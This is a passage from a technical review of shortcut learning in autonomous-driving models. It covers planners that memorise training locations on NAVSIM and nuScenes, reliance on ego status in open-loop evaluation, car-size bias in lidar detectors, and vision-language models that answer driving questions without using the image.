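The ranking of the networks stayed largely the same, but some conclusions about how to build them changed. Mapping networks convert camera images into a view from above, a step called lifting. MapTR's designers chose a lifting method called GKT because it did best in their comparison. On the disjoint nuScenes split it came last of three, at 19.0 against 20.6 and 21.0, though these differences are too small to establish a winner. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an additional task had raised its score on the original split from 56.6 to 59.8, but on the disjoint splits, depth training alone brought no significant gain. Part of the benefit these choices showed on the original split may therefore have come from better recall of the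 training locations rather than better detection of roads.

Researchers have been slow to switch to disjoint splits. *Polymap* (2025) notes that most mapping methods still used the original nuScenes split, and *PredMapNet* (2026) reports results on disjoint splits but uses the original one to choose between versions of its design. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the split by Lilja and colleagues as its default. A small, fast version of its network beats MapTRv2 on that split by 10.1 points, so performance on unfamiliar streets has improved, though from a low base.

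### Do planners remember places too?

Remembering a street is less obviously useful to a planner, which outputs a path rather than a map. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) investigated this in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, using NAVSIM, where 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They created a disjoint split that reduced this overlap to 0.2% while keeping all four cities and rare features, such as roundabouts and hotel drop-off zones, in every set.

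They trained four planners on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Latent TransFuser and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP serves as a control because it has no sensors and so can't recognise a place.

Poh and colleagues scored each version on the test set of its own split. Las Vegas supplies 33.5% of the scenes in the original test set and 55.6% in the new one, so they also scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. The version trained on the original split may still have trained on other drives through the same places, whereas the version trained on the disjoint split had not.

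The table shows how many PDM points each planner lost when trained on the disjoint split. A negative number is a gain.

| Planner | Each version on its own test set | Both on the same 7,941 scenes | Scenes where an original training drive had passed (6,769) | Scenes where none had (1,172) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 2.1 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
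| DrivoR | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | −2.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

On their own test sets, the planners seem to have lost very little, and Ego-MLP gained, so its new test set was probably easier. On shared scenes, the three planners with sensors lost 6.1, 3.8 and 3.4 points. Ego-MLP can't recognise places, so its loss of 1.5 points gives a rough idea of how much the other differences between the training sets matter.

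The last two columns provide the strongest evidence. Poh and colleagues counted a training drive as having passed if a scene from the original training set lay within 5 metres of the test scene and faced within 15 degrees of the same direction. If the original split simply produced a better driver, DiffusionDrive's advantage should appear everywhere. Instead it was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 where none had, and the 0.7 is within the margin of error. Weighting the two by the number of scenes gives

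(6,769 × 6.9 + 1,172 × 0.7) / 7,941 ≈ 6.0,

so nearly all of the overall loss comes from places that the original training drives had visited.

Visited and unvisited places also differ in other ways, which might explain the pattern. Of the 1,172 unvisited scenes, 739 are in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. But the pattern also appears within individual cities. DiffusionDrive's advantage was larger at visited places by 6.1 points in Singapore, 5.3 in Boston and 13.4 in Pittsburgh. Las Vegas had only 41 unvisited scenes, too few to tell whether the pattern holds there. DiffusionDrive's advantage was also greatest within 2 metres of a training drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres. Ego-MLP showed no such trend.

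The negative figure for Latent TransFuser is odd because it means the disjoint version did better at unvisited places. Poh and colleagues traced it to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, and the figure almost disappears when those drives are removed. They trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser three times on each split, and the overall advantage of the original split appeared in every pairing of runs. They trained DrivoR only once on each split, so its 3.4 points are less certain.

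The losses came mostly from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the other scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Leaving the road by more than half a metre was the largest single cause.

### Roads that no camera sees

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also predict a map of the car's surroundings, which shows more directly what they have memorized. About 65% of the mapped area was outside every camera image or hidden behind something. Poh and colleagues scored the visible and non-visible parts separately by intersection over union, the area where prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either covers.

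For roads, the original version of DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible ground and 0.65 on hidden ground. The disjoint version scored 0.54 and 0.48. Some success on hidden ground is normal, because roads tend to continue in predictable ways. But the original version drew hidden roads almost as well as visible ones, and it drew hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones. Both planners use only the current frame, so they couldn't have used earlier images of the hidden road. In some scenes the official map omits an area that looks drivable in the images. The disjoint versions predicted the area anyway, while the original versions omitted it, matching the training labels for that place.

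These planners had map labels during training, which might have pushed them to memorise layouts. Poh and colleagues removed the map task and trained both again, once per split. DiffusionDrive still lost about 5.5 points on the shared scenes, and Latent TransFuser's loss grew from 3.5 to 5.8 points. Learning to imitate human paths is therefore enough for a planner to memorise places. DrivoR's result supports this, since it never had a map task.

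Poh and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, a planner that detects objects and draws a map as intermediate steps, on a disjoint nuScenes split. Its mapping score fell by 59%, its L2 error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Its detection score also fell, from 41.8 to 32.8, although Yuan and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both consider overlap less of a problem for moving objects. The two versions of SparseDrive were tested on different scenes, so harder scenes may explain part of any of these drops in performance. Repeating the shared-scene comparison for detection would be worthwhile.

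### The case against memorised places

Three months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached a different conclusion. To measure how useful knowledge of a place could be, they first replaced the DrivoR planner's images of the current scene with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features contain the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the current traffic. The planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM with the stored features, 93.7 with its cameras, and 72.9 with neither.

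Knowing the place and the car's own motion is therefore nearly enough for a high NAVSIM score. This knowledge is much less useful on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, where the same planner scored 34.7 with memories and 61.0 with cameras.

In that experiment, Löwens and colleagues supplied the memories during the test, whereas an ordinary planner would have to store them in its weights during training. To find out whether DrivoR does this, they removed Pittsburgh from its training data and tested it only on Pittsburgh. Its extended PDM score on the second version of NAVSIM rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when the city was missing from training. They did the same with two towns in Bench2Drive, where the driving score rose only from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorised geography was unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

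Poh and colleagues then held Pittsburgh out of the training data for their own planners and tested them on the recorded scenes of the original NAVSIM. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Some of that drop comes from a lack of practice with Pittsburgh's general style of road, rather than from lost memory of particular streets. Even Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

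The two Pittsburgh tests differ in several ways:

- **Images.** The second version of NAVSIM has two stages. The first uses recorded images, and the second uses synthetic views from positions that the recording car never occupied. Löwens and colleagues reported a score that combines them. Poh and colleagues used only recorded images.
- **Planner.** Löwens and colleagues tested DrivoR. Poh and colleagues held Pittsburgh out for DiffusionDrive, Latent TransFuser and Ego-MLP, but not for DrivoR.
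- **Traffic.** The surrounding vehicles reacted to the planner in the test by Löwens and colleagues, but not in the one by Poh and colleagues.
- **Training data.** Löwens and colleagues report removing about 20% of the training set, whereas Poh and colleagues removed 9%.

The choice of planner probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In the shared-scene comparison, DrivoR lost 9.1 points at visited places in Pittsburgh, so it seems to have memorized that city. The extended score isn't a good explanation either, since DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points in Pittsburgh and Latent TransFuser lost 15.9 on the recorded first stage of the newer benchmark.

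The most plausible remaining explanations are the synthetic views and chance. Memories of a street's exact appearance may help little when the images are slightly distorted and the car is out of its usual position. The benchmark has only 174 recorded Pittsburgh scenes, from 19 drives, so a difference of 3.7 points could easily be noise. Löwens and colleagues give no margin of error for their result.

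Training DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh, and scoring the two stages separately on the same scenes, would settle this. If leaving out Pittsburgh lowered the score in the first stage but not in the second, that would mean the synthetic views prevent the planner from using its memory. If it lowered neither score, the finding by Löwens and colleagues would hold for DrivoR more generally. Comparing visited and unvisited places using synthetic views would also help, but each new scene takes one or two hours to reconstruct.

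The conclusions conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers. A planner that scores 93.2 on streets it may know and 89.7 on streets it doesn't know did not get most of its score by remembering streets. But leading planners on NAVSIM are often only a few points apart, so a loss of 3 to 6 points is enough to matter there. For recorded scenes, Poh and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they compared the planners on the same scenes and could show where the advantage arose. They did not test in CARLA, so their findings do not contradict the Bench2Drive result.

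### Other cities and other datasets

Testing further from home reveals more failures, but it also changes more things at once:

| Source of the test scenes | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Other streets in the same cities | Road layout and buildings | Cameras, labelling rules, traffic rules |
| Another city in the same dataset | Also road design, vegetation, the mix of vehicles and sometimes the side of the road | Cameras and labelling rules |
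| Another dataset | Also cameras, lidar and labelling rules | Only the general task |

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a version of SparseDrive trained only on data from Boston had an L2 error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Some of these increases may be due to learned behaviours such as keeping right, which is correct in Boston but not in Singapore.

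*CityGen* (2026) proposes the reverse test, training on Singapore and testing on Boston, for detection, segmentation and planning. It uses a network trained on both cities as an approximate upper limit. Because that network is trained on Boston's streets, memorisation may raise its score, which would exaggerate the drop in performance in a new city.

### Car size in 3D detection

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar-based car detectors on KITTI and four other datasets and tested each on all five. On nearby, unobstructed cars in the American Waymo dataset, a detector trained on Waymo had an average precision of 85.3, compared with 11.9 for one trained on KITTI.

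They then found that the detectors trained elsewhere were finding the cars but drawing the boxes badly. A detection counted as correct only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the volume the two covered together. When they lowered this threshold to 40% or less in tests on KITTI, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

The main problem was the size of the boxes. The best-selling car in Germany at the time was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, while the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup, about 5 metres long. If a detector draws a box 4 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high entirely inside a true box of 5 by 2 by 1.8 metres, the boxes share 10.8 of 18 cubic metres, or 60%. The detection counts as a miss even though the detector located the car correctly.

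Wang and colleagues replaced each predicted size with the true one but kept the predicted position and heading. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1. They also found that detectors predicted sizes typical of their training data even when the actual cars were a different size. Lidar usually hits only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so the detector has to estimate the rest from patterns in its training data.

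The detectors' tendency to predict a typical car size comes close to meeting all three conditions for a shortcut. The typical size is a good guess within one country, the predictions stay near that size when the real cars differ, and accuracy falls where cars are larger or smaller.

Changing the size of the training cars tests the bias directly. Wang and colleagues enlarged the KITTI cars, and the lidar points on them, by the average size difference between KITTI and Waymo cars, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. Its score on Waymo rose to 53.3 without any labelled Waymo scenes. Adding the same difference to each predicted size, without further training, raised the score only to 16.2. The detector had already adjusted its predictions a little to the Waymo cars, so the addition often made them too large.

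### Why a drop does not identify its cause

Before these checks, the fall from 85.3 to 11.9 could have had many causes, because the datasets also differ in weather and in the number of laser beams, and Waymo has about ten times as many lidar points per car as nuScenes. Even with the correct sizes, the KITTI detector still scored about 8 points lower than the one trained on Waymo.

A detector can score higher on a new dataset than on the one it was trained on. When Wang and colleagues compared predicted and true boxes from above, the detector trained on nuScenes did better on Lyft and Waymo than on nuScenes. The lidar data in nuScenes is sparse, which makes the nuScenes test hard. A useful comparison therefore needs a second network trained on the target dataset, to show what score is achievable there.

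Pedestrian detectors show a similar weakness, but there is less evidence about its cause. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020), Hasan and colleagues found that leading pedestrian detectors did well on the dataset they were trained on but poorly on others. A general-purpose object detector without adjustments for pedestrians transferred much better. They suggest that designers had fitted details such as the preset box shapes to popular benchmarks. If so, some of the bias comes from design choices rather than training. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), found poor transfer even between ECP and CityPersons, which have similar camera positions, resolution and locations. Small differences in how each team draws boxes around pedestrians could contribute to this, because they would lower the score even if the network had learned no shortcut.

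More varied training data often helps, whatever caused the drop in performance. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) trained a network to predict how driving scenes develop and used its prediction error to measure each scene's complexity. Training on 63,000 varied scenarios gave better results on a different dataset than training on 200,000 from a single area. But neither the original drop nor an improvement like this shows which regularity caused the problem.

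## Taking the camera images away from a driving planner

A planner can also score well without recognising the street, by assuming that the car will keep moving as it already is. A car travelling at 10 metres per second will be about 30 metres further on in three seconds unless the driver brakes, accelerates or turns, and for much of a typical recording the driver does none of these. An experimenter can find out how much of a score comes from this extrapolation by removing the camera images and leaving the ego status.

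### Two cheap tests

An experimenter can train a small network that never receives an image, which measures how well a planner can perform without vision. Feeding blank images to a finished planner instead measures how much that planner relies on its cameras. Both tests take little compute.

If a planner without camera images scores as well on a benchmark as planners with them, a high score on that benchmark is no evidence that a planner uses its cameras. But this result can't show that any particular planner doesn't use them, because two networks can reach the same score in different ways.

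Replacing a planner's camera images with black frames tests how much its output depends on them. If the planned path hardly changes, the images were contributing little on those scenes. A large change is harder to interpret. The planner has probably never received a black frame in training, so it may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost useful information. Repeating the test with random noise, or with images from a different drive, can show whether the result depends on the replacement. A planner that relies on recognising streets would also get worse without images, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that it was using information about the traffic.

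The results of both tests depend on which inputs remain. Besides the ego status, planners often receive the car's recent path, a command such as "turn left", or a point on the route to aim for. Each can reveal part of the path the planner is supposed to predict, so the experimenter should list these inputs and remove them one at a time.

### Copying the last action

Researchers knew about this problem before the current planners existed. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to imitate the driver can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly, but when the network is driving, the light comes on only after it has braked. The network therefore drives worse when it can see the dashboard, even though it has more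 information.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar failure in the CARLA simulator. In almost every frame of a car waiting at a red light, the car is stationary and the right action is to stay stationary. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and sometimes stopped and never set off again.

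Removing the speed reading does not necessarily help, because a network can work out the car's motion from a series of images. Wen, Lin and colleagues showed in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) that imitators given several past frames tend to recover the driver's previous action and repeat it. If a driver changes what they are doing in one frame out of 50, copying the previous action is right 98% of the time in an open-loop test, but wrong whenever the driver reacts to something. In a closed-loop test, a network that only repeated its own previous action would never begin to brake.

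Route information can be a shortcut too. Many planners in CARLA receive a target point, the next in a series of positions along the route, usually in the middle of the correct lane. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that these planners tend to draw their path straight towards the target point. This brings the car back into its lane when it has drifted, but the planner may cut the corner when the next point lies beyond a bend.

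The target point is therefore a shortcut that improves closed-loop scores. Recovery from steering errors normally suggests that a planner can detect its lane, but here it came largely from the route description. Whether this reliance on the route matters depends on how accurate the route points would be on a real car.

### nuScenes without images

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner with no sensors. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A three-layer network turns these into a path for the next three seconds. On nuScenes, its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a planner that uses six cameras to detect objects and map the road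 before it plans.

Zhai and colleagues added the inputs one group at a time:

| Inputs | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past path | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Past path and acceleration | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Past path, acceleration and velocity | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| All of these and the command | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The command contains some information about the car's future path. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "turn left" or "turn right" if the recorded car moved more than two metres to that side during the next three seconds. Planners with cameras usually get the same information, so the comparison with VAD is fair in this respect, but part of each planner's success at turning comes from the command.

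VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% compared with 0.19%, but the difference amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was also unreliable. It placed the surrounding objects on a grid of half-metre squares, and as a result wrongly counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions.

L2 errors are also hard to compare because some teams report the error at exactly one, two and three seconds, while others report the average of all errors up to each of those times. If a path's error grows steadily by half a metre per second, the first method gives (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.0 metre. The second, in half-second steps, gives (0.375 + 0.625 + 0.875) / 3 ≈ 0.63 metres. Zhai and colleagues list an error of 1.03 metres for UniAD, another camera planner, calculated by the first method. The second method gives 0.69 metres, so the image-free network's lead over UniAD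 was smaller than it appears.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, made the comparison more careful. They removed the past path from the inputs because a human driver had produced it, so it might leak information about the answer. The resulting network, Ego-MLP, receives only the ego status and the command. They also ran all the planners through the same scoring code, which checked for collisions on a finer, 10-centimetre grid, and added a baseline that drives straight ahead at the current speed.

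| Planner | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Kerb collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP (no images) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

Ego-MLP does about as well on L2 error and collisions as the camera planners that also receive the ego status. Without the ego status, the camera planners do much worse than Ego-MLP, and VAD's L2 error is higher than that of driving straight ahead.

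Ego status can enter a planner in more than one place. VAD uses it in the final planning step and also earlier, when it combines the camera images into a view from above. Removing ego status from the planning step alone raised the error from 0.37 to 0.72 metres, and removing it from both steps raised the error to 1.25 metres. A planner described as not using ego status may therefore still be getting it through the earlier step.

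Ego-MLP does so well mainly because most of nuScenes is steady driving. Li and colleagues classified 73.9% of the data as driving straight ahead. In most of those scenes, a planner can get close to the correct trajectory by keeping the current speed and direction.

This also means a planner can score worse after learning more about the road. Li and colleagues built BEV-Planner, a simple camera planner without ego status, then trained a version that also had to map the road. Mapping raised the average L2 error from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. The collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Turns made up only 13% of the evaluation scenes, so the overall scores got worse.

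### Blanking VAD's cameras

Ego-MLP shows that nuScenes scores don't require images, but VAD might still have been using its cameras. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the inputs of the finished planner without retraining it:

| Change to VAD's input | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Kerb collision rate (%) | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
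| Artificial rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 | 45.5 |

When VAD was given blank images, it could no longer detect any objects or map any of the road, but its L2 error rose by only 9 centimetres. It would be hard to tell from L2 error alone that the camera images were missing.

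VAD still made some use of its images. Blanking them increased kerb collisions by half and other collisions by more than half. The blanked planner also had a higher L2 error than Ego-MLP, which suggests that VAD had learned to depend partly on camera input. But the test does show that VAD's low L2 error came mostly from the ego status.

The speed experiment is weaker evidence of a shortcut, despite its more dramatic results. A slower car covers less ground in three seconds, so a planner should respond to its speed. Halving the speed adds about half as much error as setting it to zero, and the same amount as increasing it by half. These results fit a planner that scales the length of its path roughly in proportion to the speed it receives. The experiment shows that VAD relies on the speed reading, which is a problem only if the reading is wrong or if the planner uses it when it should be reacting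 to the road.

Li and colleagues found further signs of this reliance in their own planner, BEV-Planner. It learned much faster when it received the ego status. Without the ego status, the activity in its view from above was concentrated on the road ahead. With it, the activity was mostly right around the car and often behind it, where little could help with planning. Like the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments, the planner seems to have relied on an easier cue, here the ego status, and made little use of the images.

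### Better measures and better scenes

The kerb collision rate in these tables is the share of predicted paths that touch a road boundary. Li and colleagues introduced it because L2 error and collision rate barely penalise a path that leaves the road. They mark the boundaries on a grid of 10-centimetre squares. Ego-MLP has a higher kerb collision rate than UniAD and VAD, as expected, because it can't detect the kerb.

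The measure is still imperfect. VAD's advantage over Ego-MLP is less than half a percentage point. BEV-Planner with ego status uses camera images but does slightly worse than Ego-MLP, at 3.16%. VAD gets its best kerb score when its speed input is set to zero, because a car that stays put won't hit a kerb. Some of the marked boundaries can also be driven over, and human drivers sometimes do so.

The kerb collision rate revealed a problem that the older measures had missed. UniAD has an optional final step that adjusts the path to avoid other vehicles. This step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the kerb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%, because the planner was avoiding cars by leaving the road.

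Some researchers have taken these results to mean that open-loop testing is worthless. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), which introduces a planner called UAD, argues against this conclusion. Open-loop tests are fast, the argument goes, and the trouble lies in the choice of scenes and measures. Turns are rare in nuScenes, so they hardly affect the average. Scoring them separately makes the differences between planners visible again:

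| Planner | Straight (m) | Left turns (m) | Right turns (m) | Overall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| UAD without its training for turns | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 0.97 |
| UAD | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.16 | 0.90 |

These are L2 errors, calculated with the stricter method and without ego status in the planning step. The middle row supports the argument well because that version of UAD has a lower average error than UniAD but a higher error on both left and right turns.

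When UAD received ego status, its kerb collision rate was 1.13%, less than half that of VAD or Ego-MLP. It also did better than VAD in closed-loop driving in CARLA, with a driving score of 71.6 against 30.3 on long routes. So a good open-loop result can accompany good driving. However, this is only one comparison, and the learned planners on nuPlan did well in open loop but poorly in closed loop.

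The reply seems right but incomplete. Separate scores for turns and a kerb measure would have exposed much of what Ego-MLP exploited, but they would not fix a more basic limitation: an open-loop planner's mistakes never affect the inputs it receives next.

### NAVSIM and closed-loop benchmarks

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) leaves out most recordings in which a car could do well by holding its speed and direction. It reports that driving at constant velocity gets a PDM score of 20.6 on the remaining scenes. A network that receives only the ego status and the command gets 65.6, and human drivers get 94.8.

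Image-free planners have improved a little since then. In the experiment by Löwens and colleagues, DrivoR scored 72.9 without cameras or stored features, about 21 points below its score with cameras. On nuScenes, cameras had added almost nothing to planning performance.

A planner can get 72.9 out of 100 without any view of the road, partly because the PDM score gives credit for comfort and progress, which a smooth path at a sensible speed often earns. The command and the current turning rate also reveal a good deal about the next few seconds. A NAVSIM score of 80 is therefore only slightly above what a planner can get without images, so it makes sense to report the image-free score next to it.

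Extrapolation fails much more clearly in closed loop. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the network by Zhai and colleagues on *Bench2Drive*, their benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. It completed none of the routes successfully, while UniAD succeeded on about 16%. Its open-loop L2 error on Bench2Drive was also much higher, at 3.64 metres against 0.73 for UniAD. The recordings in Bench2Drive contain many more manoeuvres than those in nuScenes, so the high open-loop error supports the view that the choice of scenes in nuScenes was a large part of the problem.

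A low image-free score shows that a benchmark is hard to pass by extrapolating, but not that planners with cameras use the images properly. A planner may be recognising the place, as DiffusionDrive seems to on NAVSIM, or detecting a hazard without braking for it.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model for driving is built on a language model. It takes in images and text and outputs a path. Many of these models receive the car's recent motion as text in the prompt, so they can extrapolate a path from it, as Ego-MLP does.

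In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest version of Impromptu-VLA, which has three billion parameters. The model receives one front-camera image and text describing the ego status and the last three seconds of motion. They removed or damaged the image in about a dozen ways, without retraining the model, and measured the effect in open-loop tests on nuScenes and closed-loop tests on NeuroNCAP.

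NeuroNCAP turns nuScenes recordings into realistic simulations and adds a vehicle that the car will hit unless it reacts. Its score goes from 0 to 5. In this experiment, a run that left the road also counted as a failure. Each scenario was run 30 times.

| Change to the image | L2 error (m) | NeuroNCAP score | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Replaced with random noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
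| Removed | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |
| Large blocks shuffled | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1 |

Removing the image raised the open-loop error by 7.1% and lowered the closed-loop score by 14.6%. He and colleagues conclude that images matter more for interactive driving than open-loop errors suggest. This is plausible. In one of their examples, the model slowed down for a stationary car when it had the image but kept driving towards it when it did not.

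The evidence for the general claim is weak, though. Removing the image increased the collision rate by less than three percentage points, but the model crashed in about three-quarters of the runs even with an intact image, so it had little driving ability to lose.

The effects of the different changes are also odd. Shuffling large blocks of the encoded image improved the score by 8%, and a blurry image lowered it more than no image did. He and colleagues suggest that the shuffled image may have made the model more cautious. The results could also be partly noise, since the paper gives no margins of error. A fall of 14.6% is not overwhelming when shuffling the image can raise the score by 8%.

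The blurry image shows why such experiments should try several replacements. Testing only a blank image would have underestimated how much the image affects Impromptu-VLA, because a model relies on the text when it has no image but may act on a misleading one. These results come from a single model with a weak baseline, so the same experiment on a planner that usually avoids the collision would be much more informative.

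Even some recent models predict a car's path less accurately than simple extrapolation does, measured by distance. In *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) recorded 28 drives in one city with a passenger giving directions, and asked four vision-language-action models to predict the car's path for the next three seconds. Their baseline extended the path using the current speed and turning rate, which requires no training.

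This baseline had an average error of 1.33 metres. Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super did worse, at 1.89 and 1.38 metres, while Qwen-Drive did better, at 0.79. After further training on drives from the same project, all four models had errors between 0.55 and 0.78 metres.

As on nuScenes, the average distance mostly reflects stretches where nothing changes, so it doesn't show that Alpamayo 2 Super had learned less about driving than the extrapolation formula. When the car was turning sharply, the model predicted the direction correctly about 90% of the time, while the extrapolation was correct for 60% of left turns and 54% of right turns. The model was also at a disadvantage because it takes images from seven cameras and the experimenters had only one, so they gave it black images for the other six.

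Martinez-Sanchez and Greer also found signs that past motion can override an instruction. They froze the recording at the stop line of a junction and asked each model to take a legal turn that the driver had not taken. The further-trained version of Alpamayo 2 Super complied 4% of the time, and 34% of the time when they replaced its recent history with that of a parked car. This looks like the known tendency to continue the previous action. However, the experiment changed both the past images and the past motion, so it can't separate their effects.

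The effect did not appear in every model. Qwen-Drive, which received the turn as a separate command, followed it 93% of the time with the real history but only 21% of the time with a history in which the car was parked. The model may have learned that a car that has been stationary in every frame stays stationary, much as in the experiments by Codevilla and colleagues.

### Answering questions about a road the model can't see

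Language models can also answer questions about a traffic scene, such as whether the car ahead is turning. Developers use these answers to explain what a driving system is doing, but the answers are only useful as explanations if they depend on the image.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests this with multiple-choice and open questions about nuScenes images. Twelve models answered the questions with normal images, damaged images and entirely black ones. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for the seven models compared in detail. Perception questions ask how an object is moving and have three options. Behaviour questions ask what the car itself will do next and have four.

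| Model | Perception, image (%) | Perception, black (%) | Behaviour, image (%) | Behaviour, black (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

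On perception questions, four of the seven models did about as well with a black image as with a real one. People got 93.3% of these questions right with the real images, so the images contain the answer.

The models can beat random guessing without an image because the questions contain clues to the answers. Each perception question names the camera and gives the object's coordinates in the frame, and a vehicle at the edge of a side camera's view is likely to be moving differently from one straight ahead. Xie and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2-VL's answers without images varied with these coordinates. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. In the dataset that DriveBench draws on, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight", so Xie and colleagues had already rebalanced the options to make that answer correct less often.

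The other three models were much less accurate without the image. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL fell well below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because they often declined to choose an option. That would be the right response to a black image, but an accuracy score counts it as wrong, so a better test would count refusals separately.

The behaviour columns are less informative because most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing even with the image, so a black image could not lower their scores much. The Impromptu-VLA results on NeuroNCAP have the same problem.

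The problem was even harder to detect with open questions. Another language model graded these answers, and GPT-4o's answers about planning scored 75.8 with images and 73.2 without. General advice, such as keeping a safe distance, sounds reasonable in almost any scene. The models in DriveBench are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones, but this kind of grading has the same weakness whichever model is tested.

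The benchmark *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to choose driving actions in 2,610 scenarios from Chinese roads. Each prompt contains three camera frames, the vehicle speeds and a navigation instruction. In the full condition, the prompt also contains written answers to earlier questions about the scene, for example that construction work has closed the lane ahead. The condition "without vision input" keeps the images but leaves out the written answers about what is visible. *DriveAction* reports that accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average in this condition, which does not contradict DriveBench because the models still had the images.

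The 3.3 points therefore measure how much the models gain from a text description of what the images show. If the models had extracted everything they needed from the frames, these hints would have been redundant. With all the hints removed, accuracy was 8.0 points lower than in the full condition. In one example, GPT-4.1 chose to continue straight into a construction area until the text mentioned it. DriveAction's results are thus at least compatible with DriveBench's, but DriveAction doesn't test what a model would answer without any image.

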